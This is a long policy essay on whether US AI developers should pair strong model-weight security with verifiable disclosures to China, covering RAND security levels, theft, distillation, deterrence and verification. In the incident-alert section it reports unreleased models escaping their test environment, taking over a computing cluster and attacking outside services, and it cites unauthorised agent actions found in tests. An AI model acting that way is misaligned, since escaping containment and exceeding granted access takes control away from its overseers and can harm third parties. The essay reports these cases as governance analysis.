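# Pairing AI Model Weight Security with Official Disclosure to Rival States

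## Model weight security and what spying tells a rival state

Under the proposal to pair model weight security with official disclosure, AI developers make their models very hard to steal, and their government then gives a rival state certain facts about those models through an agreed channel, in a form the rival can check. The disclosure is meant to offset a side effect of the security. A state that can no longer steal from the leading developers also loses much of its information about their progress, and some analysts fear that a rival without that information would turn to sabotage or attack. The proposal mainly concerns the United States, where the leading developers are based, and China as the rival.

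### Weights and algorithmic secrets

A large language model is stored on disk mostly as a long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model does well at its task. Anyone who copies them can run the model.

The research organisation RAND (2024) shaped most later work on protecting weights. It argued that a copy is worth stealing because training a model costs far more than running it. Training a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the best of its day) takes data, research talent and an enormous amount of computing. RAND cited a reported $78 million for training GPT-4. Running the finished model costs a fraction of a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. A thief pays only the running cost, and can also use the model unmonitored and retrain it to stop refusing requests.

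A state's use for a stolen copy depends on which model it gets. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that a thief could make much money from a model already on sale, since the original developer can serve it more cheaply and freely available models may trail the frontier by only a couple of months. A model that its developer still keeps in-house could be more useful, especially if it speeds up AI research. Banerjee gives the example of a hypothetical system that makes research five times faster. A lagging country that stole it could use it in its own programme and overtake the leader.

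Spies can steal algorithmic secrets as well as model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) deals with the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper, which are secrets for as long as a developer keeps them to itself. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. A stolen training method doesn't give the thief a model to use immediately, as a stolen weight file does, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

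Model weights and algorithmic secrets also leak differently. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a defender can keep them on a few guarded servers and watch for large outflows. Algorithmic secrets are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some of the most valuable are short enough to reveal in a conversation at a party. A thief who steals the weights does not automatically get the methods. Banerjee thinks someone could learn little from the weights beyond the model's architecture, unless the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, in which case a thief might learn the methods by asking the model.

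### RAND's security levels and where developers stand

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill and defined a security level (SL) for defending against each. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL4 has also put in place everything from SL1 to SL3.

| Level | Attacks a system at this level should stop | Example of a measure new at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Multifactor authentication |
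| SL2 | Most opportunistic efforts by professional hackers | Weights on servers only, never on staff devices |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Staff reach weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that caps how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network |

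SL5 differs from SL4 as much in the priority attackers give an operation as in their skill. SL4 addresses operations that attackers can run more than a hundred times a year. SL5 addresses the handful that a leading state cares about most, and stealing a rival's best AI model could well be among them.

RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from the national security agencies. The experts it interviewed agreed fairly well on the lower levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's best effort. Work has since moved from describing SL5 to specifying it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in May, is a first version of a standard for AI data centres.

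The developers are some way below that. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 on security reviews of the two companies, in which two people familiar with the matter put both at SL3 or just below it. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair complaint about precision, but Anthropic had already acknowledged the gap in August. According to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company designed its current protections to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets that higher standard.

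Attackers much weaker than a state sometimes break into AI developers' systems. *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (CBS News, 2026) reports that in September 2026 researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) notes that they did this as part of a bug-hunting programme. Breaking into a company's systems falls far short of stealing terabytes of weights, but the leading developers are not impregnable today. The worry behind the disclosure proposal is about a future in which hardening has succeeded, meaning that security is good enough that even the best-resourced states would struggle to steal weights or secrets.

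Anthropic expects the pressure to grow in the meantime. One reason it gives is that stealing the weights becomes more attractive as developers close off other ways to obtain part of a model's ability. The main alternative is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six Chinese firms that did this to American models.

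### A stolen copy and a view of the rival's progress

Spies can bring home a copy of a rival's model, knowledge of how far the rival has got, or both. The disclosure proposal requires treating these as separate things, though people often call both "theft".

Thieves who copy a model's weights can run the model, and those who steal algorithmic secrets also gain capability, but more slowly. Spies can also learn how capable a rival's best unreleased model is, how much computing its next training run will use, and whether AI systems are now doing much of its research. This knowledge doesn't let anyone run a model, but it lets the spies' government judge whether it is three months or three years behind and whether the gap is growing.

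Knowledge of a model's abilities is also far easier to smuggle out than its weights. A single sentence can say how good a company's best internal model is, and a cap on outgoing data will not stop it. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* says that in 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about the company's technology. A hacker who reads staff messages may learn a good deal about where a company stands without access to its weights. Something similar happened at Anthropic in April 2026. Contractors at outside data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, which for roughly two weeks gave them access to Mythos Preview, a model the company had kept from general release. They never reached the weights, but anyone with such a key can question the model and learn what it can do.

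A state that steals a model also gains some very reliable knowledge, because it can test the copy at leisure. But it cannot learn about the next model, or the leader's plans for it, from that copy.

Even without spies, a rival would learn something about American models from public sources. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, head of China's Ministry of State Security, wrote that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber were signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen did not accuse anyone of having used either model against China. Both models were public knowledge, so his comments are not evidence of espionage, but they show that China's intelligence leadership follows American models by name and treats their abilities as a security matter. Public knowledge is limited, though,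 to what the developer decides to publish. *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) describes how Anthropic's August document also revealed an unreleased system more capable than Mythos 5. Until then, a foreign analyst relying only on Anthropic's announced models would have underestimated how advanced the company was.

How much a rival can still learn about a developer depends on the kind of security the developer adds. Keeping the weights on an isolated network mainly stops the rival from copying them. The measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out for protecting algorithmic secrets against states, which include government-style vetting, sealed-off teams and facilities, and limits on researchers' travel and communication, restrict what outsiders can learn much more. They note that a company could reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights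 and only level 2 on its secrets. A rival would then find it hard to steal the company's weights but could still learn about its work fairly easily. People worry about a company that takes both to the top level, because its work would also be hard for a rival to learn about.

### Why better security could make a rival more dangerous

The simplest version of the worry about incentives comes from a short argument on an online forum. If two states are racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do, and weights are easy to steal, the loser can soon copy the winner's model. That makes winning less valuable and losing less bad. Secure weights would let the winner keep its lead, which gives both states more reason to race. The author presents this as one plausible effect of better security, but says it may not be likely, or enough to make security a bad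 idea.

A little algebra shows what the argument depends on. Let *W* be the value of winning, *L* the value of losing, and *p* the chance that the loser soon steals a copy that puts the two sides level. The expected gap between winning and losing is then

(1 − *p*) × (*W* − *L*).

Suppose a stolen copy of the model puts the two sides level. If the probability of theft is a hypothetical 0.8, only a fifth of the stakes depend on who wins the race. If better security cuts that probability to 0.1, nine tenths do, and the incentive to race is four and a half times as strong. The weak point is the assumption that a copy puts the two sides level, since a thief still needs enough chips to run the model at scale, and the leader goes on training the next one. Securing the weights also changes little if freely available models are only a few months behind, because losing the race then matters less.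 The argument is strongest when the model speeds up AI research itself, because even a short lead may then widen, and a copy is the follower's best chance of closing it.

Besides the problem with incentives, hardening weight security leaves the trailing state unsure how far ahead its rival is. A state that fears permanent defeat, and cannot tell whether it is one year away or ten, has to act on an estimate. If it overestimates its rival's progress, it may strike in response to a lead that does not exist.

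Strategists would call such a strike preventive. A preventive attack, open or covert, is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later; Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is the usual example. A preemptive attack answers a strike that the attacker believes is imminent. The difference affects what disclosure would have to contain. A government that fears an imminent strike wants to know what the other side's forces are doing this week, but one tempted by preventive attack is worried about the balance of power some years out, so it wants to know how capable the rival's systems are and how fast they are improving. It is disputed how likely such an attack is and whether good information would make it less likely.

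Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, is the idea that states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. For this deterrence to stay stable, each side needs a fair idea of what the other is building, and successful hardening against spying takes that knowledge away.

If the United States shuts China's spies out of its AI developers, can it give China enough verifiable information to make a preventive attack less likely, without handing over the capability that the security protects?

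## The case for pairing strong security with official disclosure

Few people have argued for the whole pairing, so the strongest case for it has to draw on writers who each defend a part. The case has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The United States has to harden its leading AI developers, or a rival will steal a model that lets it catch up or overtake.
2. Hardening also stops the rival from seeing how far American AI has got.
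3. A rival that can't see will tend to assume the worst, and may attack because of it.
4. Some facts about a model would reassure the rival without helping it to build one.
5. So the government should disclose those facts, in a form the rival can check, and protect the rest.

### Evidence for the premises

The case for hardening rests more on what a thief could do than on known thefts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records no confirmed, public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but a successful spy has no reason to announce one. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, believes that well-resourced state hackers can already steal weights and expects them to try hardest for a model that can do AI research entirely on its own. It puts the American lead over China at about eight months, which one such theft could erase. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who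 proposed MAIM, think it implausible that a company could keep a superpower's spies out, and would secure weights against rogue actors instead. If they are right, hardening would not stop a rival superpower's spying, so there would be no lost intelligence for disclosure to replace.

Rival states could still see the buildings of a developer with strong security. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues think a state working alone can roughly track another's investment in chips and electricity, but can't reliably learn what the chips are computing. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay for AI Frontiers, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres are a poor guide to progress because a new algorithm or a better use of data can matter as much. Arnold's example is the Chinese company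 DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials when it was released in January 2025, even though the United States had watched Chinese AI closely for years.

Some security measures also involve deception. The Institute for Progress wants American intelligence agencies to help developers mislead industrial spies as well as catch them. A rival that suspects this has to doubt any information its spies still obtain. It may well doubt official statements too, which is a good reason for those statements to include facts it can check.

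Arnold's AI Frontiers essay also describes how poor visibility could lead to an attack. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a sprint to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain. They might also miss a real breakthrough, and because that could mean permanent subordination, a frightened government will lean towards attacking on thin evidence. Each side knows the other is reasoning this way, which adds pressure to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, agree that an "opaque, heavily hardened race" would invite panic. They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' work or stealing their best models.

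The fear of provoking a rival's first strike predates AI. Harack and colleagues quote the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 that a nation about to acquire an unstoppable surprise-attack weapon might have reason to renounce it, if it could find a way, to forestall a desperate first strike. Schelling's remedy was to give up the weapon, however, which goes much further than disclosing information about it.

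In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, Delaney sees a 60 percent chance that Chinese sabotage delays American AI by at least six months, for a combined probability of about 42 percent. These are one analyst's guesses, and they include cyberattacks and deniable sabotage, which Delaney thinks much likelier than missiles. Delaney also assumes that China will be tracking American AI quite well, so the estimates are little help in predicting what China would do if it couldn't. The pairing proposal depends on China being more dangerous in that case than when it is well informed, and Delaney doesn't estimate that.

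The remaining premise is that some facts can reassure a rival without transferring ability. The Institute for Progress gives this some support. It wants companies to publish far more about general AI progress and about how much of their research AI now does, and it considers the geopolitical risk manageable. It argues that most leading companies in both countries probably already know the industry-wide technical metrics, so publishing them would hardly change the balance. The Institute would still have companies withhold details of new breakthroughs.

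But a fact that China already knows, while safe to disclose, won't do much to reassure it. Companies mostly keep private the facts that would change Chinese estimates, such as how far their unreleased models are ahead of the ones they sell. The proposal works only if there are enough facts that are new to the rival but useless to its engineers.

### Who holds which part

Arnold supports hardening but also sees danger in rivals being blind to each other's AI development. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025), published eight days before the AI Frontiers essay, calls for government-audited data centres, security clearances for staff, and a classification system that would treat the riskiest models and the methods for building them as state secrets. Those measures would worsen the problem described in the AI Frontiers essay, which proposes better indicators for each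 side to watch and clearer thresholds for action. Neither essay proposes that Washington tell Beijing anything about a secured model.

Hendrycks and Khoja want transparency and verification between the two countries, but they oppose hardening AI projects against sabotage, because under MAIM the possibility of sabotage restrains each side. A government could in principle make weights hard to steal while leaving data centres easy to disable, but many measures, such as isolated networks and vetted staff, protect against both theft and sabotage.

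Delaney's policy advice depends on which outcome the reader prefers. Those who would rather see the United States race ahead should harden data centres in advance, commit to severe retaliation for sabotage, and invest in confidence-building measures to convince China that America doesn't plan to use its lead to crush it. Those who prefer MAIM should instead build data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people. They also shouldn't pursue SL5, so that rivals can see in and use cyberattacks instead of missiles. Delaney recommends research on verification to both groups because it would keep open the option of enforcing a pause or limits on AI development.

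The advice for racing comes close to the pairing proposal because it combines hardening with reassurance. However, its hardening is mostly protection against attack, in case AI development has to "go underground". Its reassurance is about American intentions, whereas the disclosure proposed here would mainly cover capabilities. A government could do both, but a verified statement of a model's capabilities doesn't prove anything about what its owner will do with it.

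The Institute for Progress recommends both halves of this pairing in a set of 23 proposals from August 2026. In Recommendation 19, it proposes that the defence and intelligence agencies and the government's AI testing centre agree on guidelines for protecting weights, particularly at SL4 or SL5, and test them in a government facility. It cites a RAND estimate of $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for an enterprise-scale version. In Recommendation 22, it proposes that the government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The two sides would start by discussing which technologies to use and whether to check each other directly or bring in a third party.

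However, the first of these recommendations is meant to extend the American lead, while the second is meant to make cooperation possible later if automated AI research becomes dangerous. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the same proposals, Fist, Khan and colleagues argue that a larger lead would give the United States a stronger position in negotiations, but they don't argue that securing the weights creates a need to reassure China. The 23 recommendations include most parts of the pairing proposal but none of its reasoning.

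### How secured weights make claims easier to check

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats security and visibility as competing goals. It lists as an open question what level of security would let states see into one another's projects while still stopping other actors from stealing weights. People who work on verification can avoid part of this trade-off, because some claims about a model are easier to check when its weights are secure.

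Suppose the United States tells China that a certain model never does offensive hacking. According to Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a checker confirming such a claim would need to know about every running copy of the model and know that the agreed oversight applies to each one. A single extra copy on unmonitored chips could be hacking even if the official copies are not. Scher and Thiergart consider several ways to track copies, such as encrypting the weights so that only certain chips can read them, or placing controls on most of the world's AI chips. They judge that keeping the weights in a small number of secured and monitored places is the most promising. Security that keeps Chinese spies from taking a copy would then also help the United States show China that no stray copies exist.

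Ordinary security trusts the model's developer, but a Chinese inspector would suspect the developer of secretly taking a copy out. Scher and Thiergart therefore want the security to hold even against the developer and to be open to international checking. An SL5 data centre built only with American interests in mind might be excellent at keeping China out and still give China no assurance that the developer hasn't taken a copy.

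Strong security also makes it less risky to let an inspector in. If a building strictly limits outgoing data, neither an inspector's equipment nor a hacker can carry out terabytes of weights. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design with one-way data links and strict partitions between systems, which builders could construct now from proven technology. Its drawbacks are limited connectivity, restricted physical access and fixed software. Fixed software suits a finished model that answers questions, but it is a poor fit for AI research because researchers change their code constantly. A model's use in AI research is probably what a rival would most like to check.

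In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) explicitly joins security and disclosure by proposing that designers treat the ability to prove things to outsiders as a security property of a data centre. Some chips can already certify that they are genuine and which code they are running. Aarne would extend this to the whole building and add tamper-evident cameras and access controls that third parties can check. The operator could then prove, for example, that a model runs with certain safeguards or has a certain general architecture, without revealing its weights. Companies would have commercial reasons to build such a system, because customers and regulators also want proof. Much of the equipment could therefore be in place before any government asked for it.

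*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, makes the same connection for a smaller device, a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights. It notes that such modules could support verification between several countries as well as prevent theft. Its experts ranked the module eighth in importance among the field's priorities.

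All of this helps mainly with claims about where a model is and how people use it. It helps much less with claims about training compute, which a checker would test against records of what the chips did months earlier. Scher and Thiergart also concede that cooperation might be unnecessary, at least for a while, if chip export controls and very strong weight security kept the United States in front, since it could then control frontier AI through its own laws. That is a fair point about agreements to limit AI, but the worry about preventive attack remains, because China would have more to fear from the American lead if both measures shut it out.

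### Forms of disclosure, from declarations to monitoring

Most writing on verification is about checking whether a state is keeping a promise, but a government could also let a rival check how capable a model is without having agreed to any limit on it. Harack and colleagues distinguish verification from confidence-building measures like those under the Biological Weapons Convention, which are useful where there is no agreed regime but are not designed to be verifiable. The pairing proposal borrows from both, since a state would offer information without a treaty, but the information is meant to be checkable.

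A written declaration is the least intrusive form of disclosure. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives an idea of what one could cover: properties of a training run, the safety tests applied, the results of capability evaluations, the model's uses, and the size of the computing resources. The disclosing government controls every word, so a declaration is weak evidence by itself. Scher and Thiergart make the same point about self-reported test results, which developers could start sharing within a year.

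In a government briefing, officials present the facts and take questions. The rival learns more because it chooses the questions, and it can learn something from a refusal to answer. An expert might accidentally reveal an algorithmic secret, so the safest people to send would be officials who know a model's results but not the methods behind them.

Incident alerts are warnings that something has gone wrong, such as a theft or a model acting outside its instructions. The Institute for Progress describes a July 2026 case in which unreleased OpenAI models broke out of their test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. If the target had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing could easily have mistaken the attack for an American operation, and a prompt alert might have prevented that. Such incidents already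 get attention in China. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), a commentary from Tsinghua University, opens with a British report of 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models during controlled tests. Alerts expose embarrassing failures, but the recipient can sometimes check an alert against an attack on its own networks.

Shared test results show what a model can do in areas both governments worry about. They reveal more than a general declaration, and they are more convincing if the rival has some say in the tests or some proof that they were run on the right model.

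Foreign inspectors who visit a site can count chips, install cameras and interview staff without any new technology. Scher and Thiergart think this access can often substitute for technical tools that don't exist yet. It also creates a serious security risk, because the inspectors see the layout of the site and the staff they interview know secrets. Scher and Thiergart advise building AI data centres away from military installations so that a visit reveals less.

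Continuous monitoring is the most intrusive form. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes devices that tap a data centre's network. Computers trusted by each side would then re-run some of the work to check that it matches what the operator declared. The system would keep the contents confidential and fit into existing data centres. No such technology is mature, though, and the Institute for Progress counts barely 50 people in the world working on technical AI verification, even on an optimistic measure.

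### A sample package for an unreleased model

In a hypothetical case, an American developer has finished a model, M, that is better than anything on sale. The company keeps M in-house, where the model does part of the company's AI research. The US government decides to tell Beijing about M through an agreed channel. The disclosure might look like this, with all figures invented.

| Item | What it tells the rival | What it withholds |
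|---|---|---|
| Status: M finished training in spring and runs only inside the company | The products on sale understate the company's best model | Project name, staff, release plans |
| Training compute: between 1 × 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁶ operations | The scale of the run, for comparison with its own | Exact total, data, training methods |
| Test scores, in broad bands, for hacking, biology and AI research | Where M is strong and roughly how far ahead it is | Test questions, M's answers, any access to M |
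| Role in research: M designs a third of experiments, and people approve every large one | Whether AI research has become fully automatic | Research topics and findings |
| Custody: the weights are at two SL5 sites | M can run in few places, and a third party is unlikely to steal it | Addresses, layout, defences |
| Use: M does no work on offensive hacking or nuclear forces | M is not currently part of a weapons programme | Users, instructions, logs |
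| Next run: six months' notice of any training above 10²⁷ operations | When to expect a much larger model | Design, budget, expected abilities |

Training compute and test scores are more revealing together than apart. Suppose Chinese engineers know from their own work that they would need 6 × 10²⁶ operations to match M's scores. If M took between 1 and 3 × 10²⁶, American methods must be between two and six times as efficient. Engineers can convert that ratio, *r*, into a lead in time. If methods improve by a factor of *g* each year, the lead in years is

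log *r* / log *g*.

If methods improve threefold a year, as they did from 2012 to 2023, the American lead in them is eight to twenty months. At the tenfold yearly rate that the Institute for Progress thinks possible now, the lead is only four to nine months.

A government can narrow that range by giving a more exact compute figure, but this also gives Chinese engineers a better idea of how large an efficiency gain they have yet to find. Even if they don't learn the method, knowing that it exists and is worth looking for can help their research. A wide range protects that information but lets China assume the worst figure in it. The government should leave the test answers out of the package because a rival could use them for distillation.

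M's role in research may matter most to a nervous rival. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would be clearly justified if a large fleet of AI systems were building the next generation of AI without people. The government can address that fear by disclosing that people approve every large experiment, but only while this is true. If it stops being true, the government has to report something alarming, lie, or drop the item from the next package. Beijing would notice the omission, so it is harder to stop disclosing a fact than never to start.

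Omitting addresses from the custody item keeps the package from serving as a target list, but it also prevents China from checking the claim, since inspectors can't visit a site without knowing where it is. The statement about use would probably reassure China the most, but it is the hardest to confirm and depends on the weights staying in those two places. It also covers only current use, so it could be true when China receives it even if an American president puts M to military use the following week.

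Notice of the next training run gives earlier warning, which makes it more useful against preventive attack, but a threshold based on compute goes out of date quickly. If training methods became ten times more efficient in a year, a run of 10²⁶ operations next year could produce a model as good as one that takes 10²⁷ today, and the United States would not have to notify China of it. The notice would have to cover expected capabilities as well as compute, and developers can't predict capabilities nearly as precisely as they can count operations.

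## The opposing cases: disclose little, or leave labs open to spying

Two opposing groups would object to the package of facts about model M. Advocates of strict secrecy would harden American AI labs and tell China almost nothing. Supporters of MAIM would leave the labs open enough for China's spies to keep watching.

### The case for telling China little

Most writing favouring strict secrecy is about what companies should publish at home or how to stop Chinese theft, so its case against official disclosure to Beijing is mostly implicit.

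Arnold wrote the August 2025 War on the Rocks article on military-grade security partly to answer Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had proposed a law requiring labs to disclose their safety evaluations and their plans for reducing risks. Arnold has written at length about the harm done by excessive government secrecy and thinks such disclosure has value, but objects that it does nothing to stop a spy. Disclosure rules suit drug companies, where the worry is whether the product is safe. Arnold thinks a lab close to artificial general intelligence is more like a private nuclear facility, and that a government should guard it accordingly.

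How much a developer reveals under Arnold's scheme depends on the model's risk. Developers of low-risk models would publish a minimum, perhaps enough for civil society to monitor them. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to run safety evaluations and be open about their work, while the state enforced secrecy for weights and new algorithms. The state-secret rules would apply in full only to high-risk models. The risk criteria include how well a model plans and how autonomously it makes decisions, so model M, which designs a third of its developer's experiments, would probably count as high-risk.

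Arnold's argument doesn't quite rule out pairing security with disclosure. A government can classify how a missile works and still announce how many it has, and it could likewise classify M's weights and training methods while disclosing M's test scores. The argument shows that transparency is no substitute for security, which supporters of the pairing already accept.

There are stronger reasons to keep quiet about an unreleased model. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, says China could use one for hacking or AI research. Chinese developers could also distil it into smaller models that need less computing, and so get around some of the American controls on chip exports. Telling Beijing that M exists and is well ahead of the products on sale would also show its intelligence services that M is worth a major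 operation. The piece also warns that Chinese hackers might come to know more about American internal models than American leaders do. In that case the government could hardly run a disclosure programme, because it wouldn't know what it was disclosing or whether it was true.

Test scores could also show a thief which developer to target. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026), who leads a Georgetown University research team on AI and cybersecurity, told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that AI developers hold a backlog of thousands of unfixed software flaws found by their models. Lohn thinks this backlog makes the companies more attractive targets. A high hacking score for M would suggest to Beijing that M's developer has a particularly good list of unfixed flaws.

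It's also hard for officials to know which facts are harmless. Arnold cites a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI on an attack that reconstructs a small model's architecture using only the power its hardware draws. Most officials would probably have considered a power reading safe to share. Lohn gives an example from ordinary software, where attackers study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes, then break into systems that haven't installed it yet. In both cases, the person exploiting the information has different skills from the person who released it, and more time.

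Secrecy advocates also doubt that China would give anything in return. Lohn recalls the optimism around the 2015 meeting between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping, when it seemed that China might agree to stop hacking companies for commercial gain. Lohn now hears much less optimism and sees hacking as one of several ways China acquires American technology, along with buying data from brokers and recruiting specialists. American taxpayers are helping to build the AI industry through energy, water and regulatory concessions, and Lohn argues that the benefits shouldn't go to China. Lohn therefore wants Congress to require developers to show they can protect their technology before they receive government support.

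The 2015 experience is a good reason not to rely on Chinese promises, but it's a weaker argument against disclosure. If disclosure made a Chinese attack less likely, the United States would benefit even if China disclosed nothing in return. The United States may also learn something from China. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who said that talks on AI safety give the United States useful insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. However, they were talking about dialogue, which is a much smaller step than revealing an unreleased model's test results.

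Lohn also gives a reason for disclosure, probably without intending to. Outsiders could not try Anthropic's Mythos, so if China wanted to know what it could do, Lohn said, "they have to steal it." If Beijing believed an official test result, it would no longer have that motive. It would still have the other motives Lohn lists, such as using the model for hacking or to help Chinese industry, so disclosure could make theft less tempting but could not replace security.

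### What the theft and distillation accusations show

American anger about Chinese copying grew during 2026, making it harder to win support for any form of disclosure. But the accusations cover two different activities, neither of which is weight theft.

One kind of spying is the theft of trade secrets. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026), who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, gave a House committee the example of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had taken more than two thousand pages, including material on how Google runs its AI data centres. Mahmood also repeats a claim by Gladstone AI that insiders believe states regularly steal frontier weights, but this is hearsay, unlike the evidence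 against Ding, which was tested in court.

Most of the accusations concern distillation. Anthropic reported in February that Chinese companies had held more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Mahmood attributes over 13 million of them to one company, MiniMax. In April Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, sent federal agencies a memo about the practice. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts and tricking models into revealing proprietary information. The memo promised that the government would share information with companies and help them coordinate. Commentators at Lawfare found this promise underwhelming.

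In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, as Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Moonshot had already released Kimi K3, a model with freely downloadable weights, and its success had intensified the debate in Washington about what Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, calls freeriding. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, the NSA, CISA and the FBI alleged in the September advisory that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, and they described distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' strategy.

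Beijing denies all this. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, who credited China's progress to its own technological strength. The American agencies claimed only that the distillation was "likely with Chinese government awareness", not that the government ordered it.

Distillation by itself is normal. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones, and that academics distil commercial models for research. The complaint against the Chinese companies is that they broke the terms of use, at enormous scale and through false accounts. Lohn isn't sure that this breaks any current American law.

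Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones with surprising regularity. Mahmood draws a bolder inference from this, arguing that copying would naturally produce such a steady gap and that independent research would be very unlikely to. But companies that read the same published papers and hire from the same pool might also lag by a fairly constant amount. Mahmood concedes that it's hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

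Distilling a model requires answers from it. Chinese firms could distil Fable 5 because they could buy access to it. They can't distil M, which runs only inside its developer, unless somebody gives them its answers. So the accusations are a weak argument against disclosing that M scores in a certain band on a biology test, as long as the disclosure leaves out its answers. They're also a poor argument for isolated weight storage, which doesn't stop a paying customer from asking a model questions.

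Washington should assume that anything it tells a Chinese ministry will reach the engineers at Moonshot and DeepSeek, because leading Chinese companies have close ties to the state and the American agencies believe the state knows about the companies' distillation. It should therefore leave any fact that would help those engineers out of its disclosures.

### Facts that secrecy can't protect

A policy of telling China nothing would withhold less than it seems to. A rival can watch data centres from outside and test any model that is on sale, and China's distillers have put millions of questions to American models. The size of the American lead in released models is also public. Mahmood's testimony includes a chart showing Chinese models about seven months behind, based on an index from the research group Epoch AI. Lohn told the commission that the gap was about half a year. In September the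 Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told an audience in Dallas that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us."

The United States would lose almost nothing by officially confirming such facts, but a supporter of secrecy can accept that and still refuse to say anything about M.

Whether that refusal is wise depends partly on how much of its lead the United States would give away. Suppose that telling China about M helps Chinese engineers catch up by *d* months, and that a Chinese attack would set American AI back by *D* months. If the lead were all that mattered, disclosure would be worthwhile when it lowered the probability of an attack by more than

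*d* / *D*.

Delaney counts a campaign of sabotage as successful if it delays American AI by at least six months, so *D* is six months here. If disclosure shortens the lead by two weeks, it has to cut the chance of an attack by about 8 percentage points. If it shortens the lead by three months, it has to cut the chance by 50 points, which is impossible on Delaney's estimates because they put the total chance of such a delay at about 42 percent.

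The calculation leaves out the damage that an attack, or a war that followed it, would do to everything besides AI. Counting that damage would favour disclosure, perhaps heavily. But the calculation also assumes that disclosure lowers the risk. If news of M frightened Beijing, the United States would both lose part of its lead and become less safe. Secrecy advocates have the better argument for facts that would save Chinese engineers months of work, but their argument is much weaker for broad facts that would save them days.

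### How MAIM relies on spying

Supporters of MAIM accept that China needs to know what American labs are doing, but they expect it to find out mostly for itself, at least at first. Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures to keep the standoff between the two countries from becoming a war.

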